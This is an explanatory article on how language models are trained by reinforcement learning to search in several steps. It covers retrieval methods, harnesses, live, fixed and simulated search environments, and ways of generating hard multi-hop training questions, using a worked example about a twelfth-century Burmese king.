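# Training Language Models to Search in Several Steps

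## What agentic search is and what it replaces

In agentic search, a language model answers a question by running the search itself. It writes a query, reads the results, works out what is still missing, and then either searches again or answers. A well-known example is deep research, the tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT that browses the web and writes a cited report. Language models need search because their knowledge from training is incomplete and goes out of date. A model that answers from memory alone may also invent what it does not know, and it cannot point to the passages that support its correct answers.

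Earlier systems combined language models with search engines, but a designer fixed the steps in advance. In agentic search, the model chooses the steps. Developers first got models to do this by showing them examples or writing instructions. Since early 2025, many have used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes whatever led to better scores more likely.

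### Retrieval-augmented generation

The older arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system searched once, with the user's question as the only query. It compared the question with 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia and passed a handful of the best matches to a model that wrote the answer. On Natural Questions, a test built from real search-engine queries, the system gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model that answered from memory scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters, compared with 400 million for the model that wrote the RAG system's answers.

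Most later systems keep that order. A retriever takes a query and returns the best-matching passages from a collection of text, the corpus. Sometimes a reranker then sorts these passages, and a language model answers from the ones at the top. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the retrievers for plain text into three families.

The standard method for keyword retrieval is a formula called BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It takes little compute and works well on names, identifiers and code, but it handles paraphrase poorly. A search for "monarch" gives no credit to a passage that only has "king". Dense retrieval addresses this by using a neural network to turn every passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, before any query arrives. The network does the same to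 the query, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors match it best. "Monarch" and "king" end up with similar vectors, but precision is limited because the method never compares the query and passage word by word. Hybrid retrieval runs both methods and merges the two rankings, often by giving each passage points for its place in each list and adding them up. Tang and colleagues call it a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases, though it requires keeping two indexes.

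A reranker is a second, slower model that processes the query together with the candidates and puts the most useful ones first. Processing a whole corpus this way would take far too long, so the retriever first selects a broad set of candidates and the reranker orders only those.

### Why one query is not enough

Answering the question "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch belong to?" takes three facts. The king who reigned from 1171 to 1174 was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because its answer needs several facts, and the searcher has to find one to know what to look for next.

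A system that searches only once has to use the question as it stands, which names neither king. The retriever may return a passage that introduces Naratheinkha and gives the dates of his reign, but a 100-word passage may not name his father. It may also return passages on Narathu, whose reign ended in 1171, and on Naratheinkha's successor, Sithu II, whose reign began in 1174, and nothing in the question shows which of the two is the father. Returning more passages improves the odds of finding the answer but also gives the model more irrelevant text to read. The system needs to search for "Naratheinkha father", but it can't write that query until an earlier search has found Naratheinkha's name.

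*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. The question is what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. A first search finds the ride's Wikipedia article, which leads to the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but does not name the country. A second search, on Mack Rides, finds the country. A better retriever would not help much, because the text that holds the answer shares almost no wording with the question.

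A model can answer the Burma question without finding any evidence about the father. A passage on Naratheinkha is likely to mention that he was a Pagan king, and the model can correctly guess that his father belonged to the same house.

### Who decides the next step

Tang and colleagues call a search system agentic when the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to ask and how often. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the order of steps, including any loops. "Iteration or decomposition alone does not make retrieval agentic," they write, because a fixed program can do both.

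IRCoT, the method that Khot and colleagues propose for questions like the one about Lost Gravity, comes close to agentic search but gives the model less control. It first searches with the question itself. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, the program uses that sentence as the next query, and the two steps alternate until the model writes "answer is" or reaches a limit of eight steps. This would probably work on the Burma question. The model's first sentence would name Naratheinkha, the search on that sentence would bring up Narathu, and another round would reach the dynasty. The model's reasoning shapes every later query, but the model cannot skip a search it does not need, word a query separately from its reasoning, or try a second wording when the first finds nothing.

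The same is true of a pipeline that rewrites the query, searches, checks whether the passages suffice and repeats the process if they do not. A language model may do the check, but it decides only whether to continue, and the designer has already set the steps that follow. FLARE, another method in the survey by Tang and colleagues, searches whenever the model is unsure of its next sentence, but the designer sets that rule.

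*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary more loosely, grouping IRCoT with systems in which the model calls a search engine as a tool. The stricter definition is more useful for training a model to search, because training can improve only the decisions the model makes. If a program searches after every sentence, the model can't learn when to search.

*SearchSkill* (2026) describes agentic search in its simplest form. At each step, the model either issues another query or gives an answer, which ends the attempt, based on the question, its earlier queries and the passages they returned. The number of searches is limited. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) defines agentic search much more broadly, as agents doing "searchy stuff". Its definition includes tools for reading documents, running analyses and saving notes, as well as tasks as large as writing a research report.

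Even on the broad view, the model does not control everything. A program called the harness runs the searches, returns the results and enforces limits. In *Harness-1* (2026), the agent has at most 40 turns and is instructed to end the search once its working text is more than 90% full. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), once 70% of the time has passed, the harness inserts an instruction to stop using tools and answer from the evidence collected so far. Tang and colleagues accordingly treat agency as a matter of degree.

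Control over the search is also separate from the type of retriever, since a fixed pipeline could use either keyword or hybrid retrieval. The Pi-Serini agent uses only keyword retrieval. Each query fetches up to 1,000 ranked documents but shows the model excerpts from only the top five, and the model can page further down the list without searching again. The agent in *Harness-1* has several tools, including hybrid search, exact text matching and a command that opens a full document. For the Burma question, it might use hybrid search to find the king of 1171-1174 and then search for the exact text "Naratheinkha".

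### From demonstrations and prompts to reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was the first prominent system in which a language model steered its own web search. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to send a query to Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, save a quotation or stop. To teach it these commands, they had people answer questions in the same browser and trained the model to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second model to predict human preferences.

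Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the predicted preference as the score. Human judges preferred the resulting model to the one trained only by imitation 58% of the time. Having the imitation model write 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted preference did better, at 68%. Adding reinforcement learning to this method brought no significant gain, so the best WebGPT model did not use it. Judges preferred that model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

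Collecting demonstrations is expensive, and as models grew stronger, researchers found that a few examples in the prompt could replace thousands in training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with six worked examples that alternated written thoughts, actions and their results. The model could look up a Wikipedia page by name, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. On the multi-hop test HotpotQA, it gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.4% when the same model reasoned from memory.

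Yao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers from both methods and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. A small test suggested that training could help. With models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. After training on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts, it was the best of the four, and the smaller model then beat every prompting method on the larger one. Yao and colleagues named reinforcement learning as a possible next step.

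IRCoT followed two months later, with its fixed loop. Its contribution was to measure how much repeated searching helps. With GPT-3, it found between 11 and 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did, depending on the test. On one of the four tests, the extra paragraphs didn't improve the answers, probably because GPT-3 already knew the facts.

By the start of 2025, some models could reason at length before answering, and *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) connected one of them to a search engine. Li and colleagues had noticed that such a model often hedges when it lacks a fact, using the word "perhaps" more than 30 times in an average answer on a set of very hard science questions. Search-o1 instructs the model to write a query whenever it meets a gap in its knowledge. The program then pauses the reasoning, fetches documents, has the same model condense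 them in a separate step, and inserts the result where the reasoning stopped. Li and colleagues did not train the model to do this. They report that a single search on the original question did not effectively close the gaps, since each step of a long argument may need a different fact.

Prompting can only draw out skills a model already has, and Jin and colleagues doubt that models can use a search engine well without practice. Training on demonstrations requires many good recorded searches, which are hard to get. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add in *R1-Searcher* that a model trained this way may memorise particular solution paths and do poorly on unfamiliar questions. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no recorded searches, and it had just produced large gains in mathematics and coding.

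OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives ChatGPT new web research skills* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the model learned to plan a search and to backtrack through reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *deep research*, adds that another model graded its responses against known answers where a task had one and against written criteria otherwise.

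Academic groups published their own methods in March. Song and colleagues trained two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 8,148 questions without demonstrations, after a short warm-up that rewarded them only for searching in the right format. The 7-billion model had not been trained to follow instructions, but it matched or beat the other on all four tests. Search-R1, published the same month by Jin and colleagues, scored only the final answer. WebGPT had needed human demonstrations to begin training and human preferences to score its answers, so the new methods made training a search agent much cheaper.

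The Burma question can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. After a passage about Naratheinkha, for instance, the model has some probability of searching for the father, answering at once, or sending a useless query, and training changes these probabilities. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt, including all its reasoning, queries, returned passages and final answer. The reward is the score for an attempt, in the simplest case 1 for "Pagan" and 0 for anything else.

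The advantage is how much better an attempt, or a single action in it, scored than its baseline. Suppose the model tries the Burma question four times and gets it right once. The baseline is the average reward, 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has one of minus 0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and the choices in the others less likely. If all four attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the one success came from the shortcut, a single search and a guess about the father's dynasty, it gets the same advantage as a full search would.

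## Building the search environment

Reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same question, and every attempt needs a working search tool. The search environment that provides it consists of the harness, the tools that the harness can run, and the text that those tools search. Developers choose all three before training begins, and their choices affect both the cost of training and what the model learns.

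### The rollout loop

Search-R1 has one of the simplest loops, and later projects reuse it with small changes. The prompt contains the question and a short set of rules. The model must reason whenever it receives new information. If it lacks some knowledge, it can search "as many times as you want", and when it needs nothing more, it answers without explanation. The model marks its reasoning, queries and answer with tags, which are short labels that open and close a stretch of text. The harness puts another pair of tags around the search results. Jin and colleagues limited the prompt to format and gave no advice on when to search or how to break up a question, because they wanted to see which habits training would produce unaided.

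During a rollout, the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time until it finishes a query. The harness then pauses the model, runs the query, and adds the top three passages to the text, up to 500 tokens. The model continues writing with the question, its earlier writing and the passages in its context. Training later masks the passages, since the model did not write them. When the model finishes an answer, the harness ends the attempt and sends the answer for scoring.

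Models make formatting mistakes, especially early in training. If the model stops without completing either a query or an answer, the harness adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets it continue. Every search, mistake and answer counts as an action, and Search-R1 allows four. The model can therefore search at most three times and still answer. If it uses all four actions without answering, the attempt ends and receives no reward.

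A rollout on the Burma question might go as follows. The model reasons that it has to identify the king first and searches for "king of Burma 1171 to 1174". One of the three passages describes Naratheinkha, a king of the Pagan dynasty who reigned in those years. The model reasons that it now needs to find his father, but it stops without writing the tag that closes its query. The harness adds the error message, and the model has now used two of its four actions. It tries again with "Naratheinkha father" and the correct tags. One passage names Narathu as the father, and another describes Narathu as a king of the Pagan dynasty. With its last action, the model answers "Pagan". Without the formatting mistake, it could have used one more search to check Narathu's dynasty.

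Models trained this way do sometimes check their answers. Jin and colleagues show a rollout in which a model was asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious. The model searched for the perfume and learned that the singer was Britney Spears, then searched again and found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search for McComb's location before answering. Jin and colleagues describe this as self-verification, although the second search had already given both the city and the state.

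### Fixed corpus, live web or simulated search

Search-R1 searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using a dense retriever called E5. The developers run both on their own machines, so searches are free and the same query always returns the same passages. If two training runs turn out differently, the developers can rule out a change in the search results. They can also choose how many passages the model sees. Jin and colleagues trained versions that received one, three or five passages per query, and these gave the exact answer 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0% of the time, averaged over seven tests. A single passage probably misses too much, and the irrelevant text among five may have taught the model not to rely on search results.

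A fixed corpus is less realistic than the web. It may lack the answer or hold an outdated one, and its passages are already cut to length, whereas web pages vary in layout and often surround the useful part with irrelevant text. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the live web. The model could search, which returned the titles, addresses and short extracts of the top ten pages, or open a page from the list. Each training step ran 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, 4,096 in all, and each attempt could make up to ten tool calls.

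Most of the engineering went into handling these requests. Zheng and colleagues spread them over a cluster of 50 servers. Search providers limited the request rate, to 200 per second in one example, and some websites blocked the crawler by returning irrelevant content or nothing at all. The harness retried failed calls and reused stored results for queries repeated within seven days. Reusing results lowered the cost of searching, but training was still only partly repeatable because the web kept changing.

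DeepResearcher did better than agents that had trained on Wikipedia alone. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions, another model judged 72.8% of its answers correct. The better of two Search-R1 models got 57.6%, and the R1-Searcher model of Song and colleagues got 65.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement" for a capable research agent. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the Search-R1 models also had only Wikipedia to search during the test, while some Bamboogle answers lie outside it. R1-Searcher could use a web search engine, but only to find Wikipedia pages. The agents had also trained on different questions. On HotpotQA, whose answers are in Wikipedia, DeepResearcher led Search-R1 by only 64.3% to 63.0%.

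Live search is also expensive. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimated that Google results for a training run with about 64,000 searches would cost $586.70, a little under a cent per search. Their run made 64,000 attempts, so the estimate allows only one search per attempt. Three searches per attempt would triple the cost.

Sun and colleagues replaced the search engine with a second language model that writes the search results. Its prompt instructs it to act as Google and write five documents of about 30 words each. The prompt also includes the question that the policy is working on and the correct answer, so that the simulator can write about facts it does not know. The word "useful" or "noisy" in the prompt sets whether the documents should help. To make the output look like real results, they recorded searches on a real engine, had a model label each document by whether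 it answered its query, and fine-tuned the simulator on these examples. Renting hardware for the simulator would cost between $17.70 and $70.80 for the same 12-hour run, depending on the simulator's size.

The simulator also lets the developer choose how hard the search is, which no real engine offers. Sun and colleagues began with mostly useful documents and increased the share of noisy ones as training went on. At step i of m, the chance of noisy results is p = s + (e − s)(4^(i/m) − 1)/3, where s and e are the chances at the start and end. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, p rose from 0 to 75% but was only 25% at the halfway point, so the model had time to learn the basic routine. A 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 34.5% exact answers with the rising schedule and 32.6% with p fixed at 50%.

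The simulator's documents may be false. One "useful" document about the 2018 Tour de France put Geraint Thomas in third place, although he won the race. A simulator that has the answer can also reveal it in response to a bad query. Given "Pagan" as the answer to the Burma question, it could mention the dynasty in response to a vague query that would have failed on a real search engine, and training would then reinforce that query.

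These flaws had little visible effect in Sun and colleagues' tests, where every model searched with Google. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with Google gave exact answers to 32.8% of questions. Policies trained with simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 30.5%, 33.5% and 34.5%. These small differences suggest that a good simulator can stand in for Google when training on short factual questions of this kind. Longer research tasks are a harder test because the agent has to open pages and weigh sources, and 30-word documents give it nothing more to open.

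A local copy of part of the web combines features of the other approaches. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Wikipedia and BBC News articles and had a model write questions from them. For each question, they deleted the source article from the corpus and downloaded related pages from the live web, so that the agent had to find the answer by another route. The corpus grew to about 32 million pages from more than a million websites. To keep search fast, they computed a single vector for each page from its title and a summary, which makes the index about a tenth of the size of one built from passages. A search takes about 0.15 seconds and opening a page about 0.17, which they report is 10 and 46 times faster than the online services they would otherwise use.

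After a short period of imitation training, their 4-billion-parameter model trained entirely on this copy and was then tested on the live web. It scored 78.0% on Xbench-DeepSearch, a set of research questions, compared with 75.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch, a model with 30 billion parameters. On BrowseComp, a much harder test, the smaller model scored 27.5% and Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4%. The results also reflect the questions and the training schedule, so they do not isolate the effect of the environment, but they show that an agent can learn on a frozen copy and then work on the live web.

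### How the training search engine changes the model

In a follow-up to Search-R1, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately with four search engines over the same 2018 Wikipedia. One engine returned random passages, one used BM25, and two used E5. One E5 version compared the query with every passage. The other was faster because it used an approximate index, which compares the query with only part of the corpus and misses some matches. They then ran seven tests on each trained model, using the engine it had trained with.

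| Search engine | Average exact answers | Searching habit after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 24.1% | Stopped searching early in training |
| BM25 | 35.2% | Searched more and more often |
| E5, approximate | 37.9% | Made a moderate number of searches |
| E5, exact | 43.0% | Made a moderate number of searches |

These habits come from the reward. When results never help, attempts that search score no better than attempts that answer from memory, so training doesn't encourage the model to keep searching. BM25 often needs several wordings before it finds the right passage, so the model that used it learned to try again. This made it fairly strong on multi-hop questions. It scored 40.4% on HotpotQA and 37.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test, compared with 37.2% and 28.7% for the model that used the approximate E5 index. These questions depend on names, which keyword search handles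 well.

The scores in the table mix two effects, since a better engine helps during the test as well as during training. To separate them, Jin and colleagues took three models, each trained with a different engine (BM25 or one of the two versions of E5), and tested each with all three engines and Google. With Google on Bamboogle, the models scored 49.6%, 52.8% and 56.0%, in the order of the table, a difference of four questions at each step. The engine used at test time mattered far more. Averaged over the three models, Bamboogle scores were 27.7% with BM25, 42.9% with exact E5 and 52.8% with Google. On a set of graduate-level science questions, scores stayed around 30% with every engine, so better search does not help on every task.

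Developers can save money by training an agent on a fixed corpus and switching to a better search engine afterwards, provided that the training engine is good enough for searching to help. These agents made good use of Google after training on a fixed corpus, which also weakens the case for training on the live web, at least for short factual questions.

### Richer tools

In Search-R1, the model can only search or answer, so it cannot read beyond the passages its queries return. A tool that opens whole documents removes that limit, but a long page can crowd out everything else the model has gathered. DeepResearcher uses a separate reading agent that goes through the page one segment at a time. After each segment, the agent notes anything relevant and decides whether to read on, and the main model receives only the notes. If the opening segments are mostly irrelevant, the agent skips the rest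 of the page, which saves time but can miss an answer near the end.

Chroma (2026), a company that makes a search database, gave its agent Context-1 a wider set of tools. Context-1 has 20 billion parameters and returns a ranked list of documents for another model to answer from. Its main tool runs a hybrid search, reranks the top 50 candidates and returns the best of them. The agent can also read a document in full, discard passages it no longer needs, and search by regular expression, a pattern that matches strings of characters. For the Burma question, the pattern "1171.{1,5}1174" would find any passage where the two years are separated only by a hyphen, a dash or the word "to". A dense retriever may return a passage about a different reign, but the pattern works only if the dates appear in that form.

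The model can also issue several calls at once, which saves time when the searches do not depend on one another. After training, Context-1 made 2.56 calls per turn, up from 1.52, and finished in 5.2 turns instead of 6.7. For the Burma question, the model could try several wordings of the first query at once, but it would still need the king's name before searching for the father.

In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short Python program instead of a query. The program can use five functions: keyword search, dense search, merging ranked lists, removing duplicates, and reranking. The harness runs the program and returns only what it prints. On the Burma question, a program could retrieve 20 passages about the king of 1171-1174 from each of the two retrievers, merge the lists, rerank the result and print the best three. The model then reads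 only three passages, although the program has processed up to 40. In a standard loop, the model has to read more text when the search is wider.

This freedom makes training harder because a program may succeed only when several choices are right together, and the reward for the final answer does not show which choice was wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone quickly stopped using the reranker when its only training data was the single-fact questions of Natural Questions. When Kim and colleagues added HotpotQA to the training data, the same model learned to use both keyword search and reranking in nearly every attempt, even on the single-fact questions.

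Kim and colleagues also developed a method they call program mutation. During training, they take the last program from an unsuccessful attempt and keep its queries, but change which retriever it uses, how many passages it fetches, and whether it reranks them. They run the variants and keep those that retrieve the needed evidence. The model then trains briefly by imitation on these corrected attempts before reinforcement learning resumes. One round of this was generally enough.

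With program mutation, models of 4 and 8 billion parameters gave 51.5% and 53.1% exact answers on average over seven tests. Search-R1 training on the same models reached 46.9% and 49.4%. Kim and colleagues also measured each addition separately:

| What the model could use | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense search only | 47.3% | 48.5% |
| Dense and keyword search | 47.8% | 49.1% |
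| All five functions | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| All five, with program mutation | 51.5% | 53.1% |

Having the model write programs helped little when the programs could only run searches. The larger model benefited most from the full set of functions, and the smaller one from program mutation. Some of the gain may come from the reranker, which is itself a 4-billion-parameter model. The Search-R1 models in this comparison used dense search without a reranker, and a fixed search tool with one might have closed part of the gap.

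The clearest advantage came on GlobalQA, a test with questions about a whole collection, such as how many documents meet some condition. A program can check many candidates and print only the matching identifiers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 13.6 for Search-R1. Both scores are low, but the 8-billion-parameter model needed only 1.00 to 1.27 retrieval rounds per question, compared with more than two for Search-R1, and training ran up to 5.8 times faster.

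### Search traffic during training

Reinforcement learning requires many searches because the model attempts each question several times. In each training step, Chroma ran eight attempts at each of 128 questions, and these 1,024 trajectories produced tens of thousands of searches. The load comes in bursts because the agents alternate between writing and searching. It peaked at more than 3,000 queries a second, over 15 times the limit of 200 requests a second that Zheng and colleagues mention. Chroma ran the searches on its own database, kept several copies of each collection, and sent each call to a random copy. It reports no search failures during training.

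Over a whole run, the LiteResearcher agent made 73.2 million tool calls. If all of them had been searches, they would have cost about $670,000 at the price Sun and colleagues assumed for Google results, but some of the calls opened pages instead. A local copy of the web avoids these fees but needs storage, an index and servers that can handle the volume of calls.

The processors running a simulated search engine are busy while the agents search but idle while the policy updates, so Sun and colleagues suggest sharing one simulator among several training runs. Search programs reduce the number of rounds but can move the load elsewhere. When training needed a reranker, Kim and colleagues ran it on a second machine with eight high-end processors, as many as they used to train the model.

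## Writing questions that require several searches

Training also needs questions with known answers, and these questions determine how much searching the model practises. If one search is enough to answer every question, training gives the model no incentive to learn to run a second. Developers first used existing question sets, which researchers had built mostly for testing. They now use language models to write most of the harder questions.

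### Why ready-made questions teach short searches

Natural Questions and HotpotQA are free and large. But each Natural Questions item asks for one fact, which a search on the question's own words often finds, and a model that Lewis and colleagues used for comparison answered more than a third of the questions correctly from memory alone. HotpotQA asks for linked facts, but these facts come from Wikipedia, which language models have largely memorised. On another set of Wikipedia questions, Chroma saw models put a remembered answer straight into a query instead of searching for it.

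HotpotQA can still help train a model that is weak at searching in several steps. Chroma's base model scored 0.60 out of 1 on it, and Context-1, the trained version, scored 0.97. The leading commercial models scored 0.98 or 0.99. Models at that level succeed on nearly every attempt, so they have little left to learn from it.

Most developers who want harder questions imitate BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI whose questions are hard to answer and easy to check. One question is to identify a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man, but no single clue is a good place to start searching. People wrote these questions by hand, and *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that human annotators left more than half of them unsolved after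 two hours on each. Writing tens of thousands by hand would cost too much.

Automatic methods work backwards. A program picks the answer first, collects facts that lead to it, and then hides the facts behind vague descriptions.

### Turning documents into clues

Chroma generated more than 8,000 training tasks from web pages, company filings and patents. For a web task, a language model receives a type of answer and a topic taken from a random Wikipedia title. In one case these were a date and "1878 in Belgium". The model searched the web and collected pages on the Great Synagogue of Brussels, the history of Belgium's Jews, and an ocean liner launched late in 1878. It then rewrote the facts as clues, describing the synagogue as a sacred structure in a western European capital and the year of its completion as the year an English shipyard launched a Belgian liner. The question asks when the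 building was inaugurated, and the answer is 20 September 1878. Specifying the type of answer keeps the questions varied. Without it, the model kept collecting the kinds of facts it had seen in the prompt's examples.

The next step checks that the pages support the clues. A model copies out passages from each page, together with the words of the clue that each passage supports, and code confirms that the passages appear on the page. Chroma uses this method because it considers it unreliable to ask a model whether a page is relevant. It discards the task if any page has no matching quotation or if no page contains the answer. A human checker then only has to compare pairs of short quotations.

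Chroma also collects ten distractors for each web task. These are pages that fit some of the clues but point to a different answer, such as one about the Great Synagogue of Rome. The program throws out any distractor that contains the correct answer.

Finally, the answer to one task can become the start of another. From the synagogue's date, the model wrote more clues about a conflict that began that year in a southwestern territory and a film the conflict inspired. The searcher now has to find the date before reaching the final answer, *Young Guns*. Chaining sets the number of hops, up to four for web tasks and three for company filings.

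Chroma adapted this procedure from WebExplorer, which writes questions and obscures them in separate stages. Liu and colleagues had a model explore the web starting from a Wikipedia topic and write a question, then revise it five times, removing or blurring the most revealing clues. One question about a football final originally named Manchester United as the losing team and gave the age at which the goalscorer died. The final version drops the age and calls the team a "First Division giant". Over the whole set, these revisions cut the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 86.6% to 67.1% and raised its average number of turns from 7.9 to 9.9. The process produced about 40,000 questions. Chroma found that a single pass was enough if the prompt included good examples.

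The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. A model may fail a question because finding the answer takes more searching, or because several answers fit once the clues are removed. Chroma criticises WebExplorer for not verifying the documents behind each question.

### A tree of ambiguous clues

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) controls ambiguity more directly. It starts from an uncommon target that reliable sources describe well, such as one issue of a journal, an archive entry or a sports match. A model writes several core clues about the target and lists the candidates that fit each one. Each core clue must fit at least a minimum number of candidates, but only the target may fit all of the core clues. The model then adds some even broader clues, which are true of the target but invite fruitless searches.

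The model then expands each clue into a branch of a tree by replacing a name in the clue with a description built from further clues. In an invented example, "She studied under Anna Berg" might become "she studied under a chemist who had worked at a mint". If the new clue names the mint, the model can replace that name too. The description does not have to identify Berg by itself, so a searcher may need to consider several chemists until a clue in another branch rules out the others. The model writing the question doesn't have this problem because it already knows the target.

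Each question then goes through two checks. First, a model searches for another answer that satisfies the whole question. If it finds one, the question is sent back to have another distinguishing clue added. Second, a strong model tries to solve the question from scratch. The question passes only if this model returns the intended answer with supporting sources.

After these checks, a solver model attempts the question with web access. If it succeeds in fewer turns than a chosen threshold, Pang and colleagues assume the question has a shortcut. A repair model then uses the successful route to identify clues that were too easy to search for, and weakens or replaces them before the checks run again. If the solver fails, the program labels the question hard and sends it for another review of whether it has a single, findable answer. Pang and colleagues' experiments compare training methods,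 not ways of writing questions, so they do not show how much the tree or the repair loop contributes.

### Composing questions from a database

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rely less on a language model. They use Wikidata, a database that stores facts as relations between entities, such as "Naratheinkha, father, Narathu". They keep a relation only if a sentence in a 2019 copy of Wikipedia mentions both entities, and they record the passage.

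A program then joins relations into questions. In a chain, the answer to one step is the subject of the next, so each step must have exactly one answer. "Father" usually meets this condition, but "employer" often does not. The program can also combine two relations that each have several answers but share only one, as in "Which university did both person A and person B attend?" A language model writes a description of the starting entity so that the question does not name it, and templates supply the rest of the wording. The 14,000 training questions include 2,500 with one hop, 3,300 with two, 4,900 with three and 3,300 with four.

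The record for the Burma question, one of their examples, lists a subquestion for each of the three facts and the passage that answers it, and shows which subquestions depend on an earlier answer. With such records, training can reward the model for the evidence each search finds as well as for its final answer.

The method produces precise labels with little effort, but the questions are monotonous, all beginning with "What is the name of". The number of hops in a question also need not match the number of searches used to answer it. In one recorded attempt at the Burma question, the model put the reign, the father and the dynasty into a single query. It retrieved passages on both Naratheinkha and Narathu, which contained two of the three facts and lacked only the link between father and son.

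### Obscuring the Burma question

The Burma question can also show how obscuring works. The dates are the easiest thing to search for, so "1171-1174" becomes "about three years in the second half of the twelfth century". "Burma" becomes "mainland Southeast Asia". These changes lose information, so the writer adds a clue about Naratheinkha's successor, Sithu II, without naming him:

> A king in mainland Southeast Asia reigned for about three years in the second half of the twelfth century. The next king was the second to bear his name. Which dynasty did the short-reigning king's father belong to?

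Another model would check that only one king fits by searching the histories of neighbouring kingdoms, such as Angkor and Champa, for a second match. If it found one, the writer would restore a detail, perhaps by replacing "mainland Southeast Asia" with "what is now Myanmar".

A model can still guess "Pagan" from the new wording, since that dynasty ruled much of Burma at the time. Vaguer clues would not prevent this, so the writer has to ask for something else, such as the father's name.

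Even then, a single list of Burmese kings may give the length of each reign, the successor and the family relationship, so one page could contain the answer to every clue. The writer could replace one clue with a fact from another kind of source, such as the history of a temple. A strong model may also know the kings of Pagan from memory, in which case it would be better to start from a more obscure person.

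### Shortcuts

*FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of four such shortcuts. One page may support several clues, as the list of kings does. One clue may be enough to find the answer. A question with four clues to the year 1951 was solved with a single search about the first regular colour broadcasts on American television. A question may also contain words that work as a query. One about a Canadian union leader included his remark that people "want to work, not protest", and searching for that phrase returned his name, Jack Munro. Finally, the model may recognise the answer. Given clues about a Roman conqueror, a boundary river and a legendary queen, a model proposed Cleopatra before searching.

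These shortcuts work because a solver needs only enough clues to single out the answer. Let P be any set of clues that does so. Let M(P) be the smallest number of searches that can gather the evidence for P, and d(P) the length of the longest sequence of searches in which each depends on something found by the one before. A solver that neither guesses nor uses its memory then needs at least

min over P of max(M(P), d(P))

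searches. The minimum covers every set of clues that identifies the answer, including sets the writer never noticed. Adding clues therefore cannot make the shortest route longer, because every old route remains open.

A long search can hide this problem. Deng and colleagues ran a strong model on 200 questions from each of several datasets. On the OpenSeeker questions, successful attempts averaged 50.2 searches, but the correct answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. The model must have spent much of its later effort checking that answer or following other leads.

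Their own method tries to block each shortcut while writing the question. It uses obscure starting points where possible, especially those without an English Wikipedia page, and takes facts from different sources. It also derives facts that probably no page states, such as that two artists performed at the same venue. Where possible, it uses clues that fit many people, so it would describe Marie Curie by her work at a French university rather than her Nobel Prizes in two fields. A strong search agent then attempts every draft question. If the agent needs fewer than 30 searches, a model makes the revealing clues vaguer, and if the agent fails, the model makes the vague clues more specific. One round of repair raised the average number of searches for drafts that had been too easy from 28.7 to 55.6.

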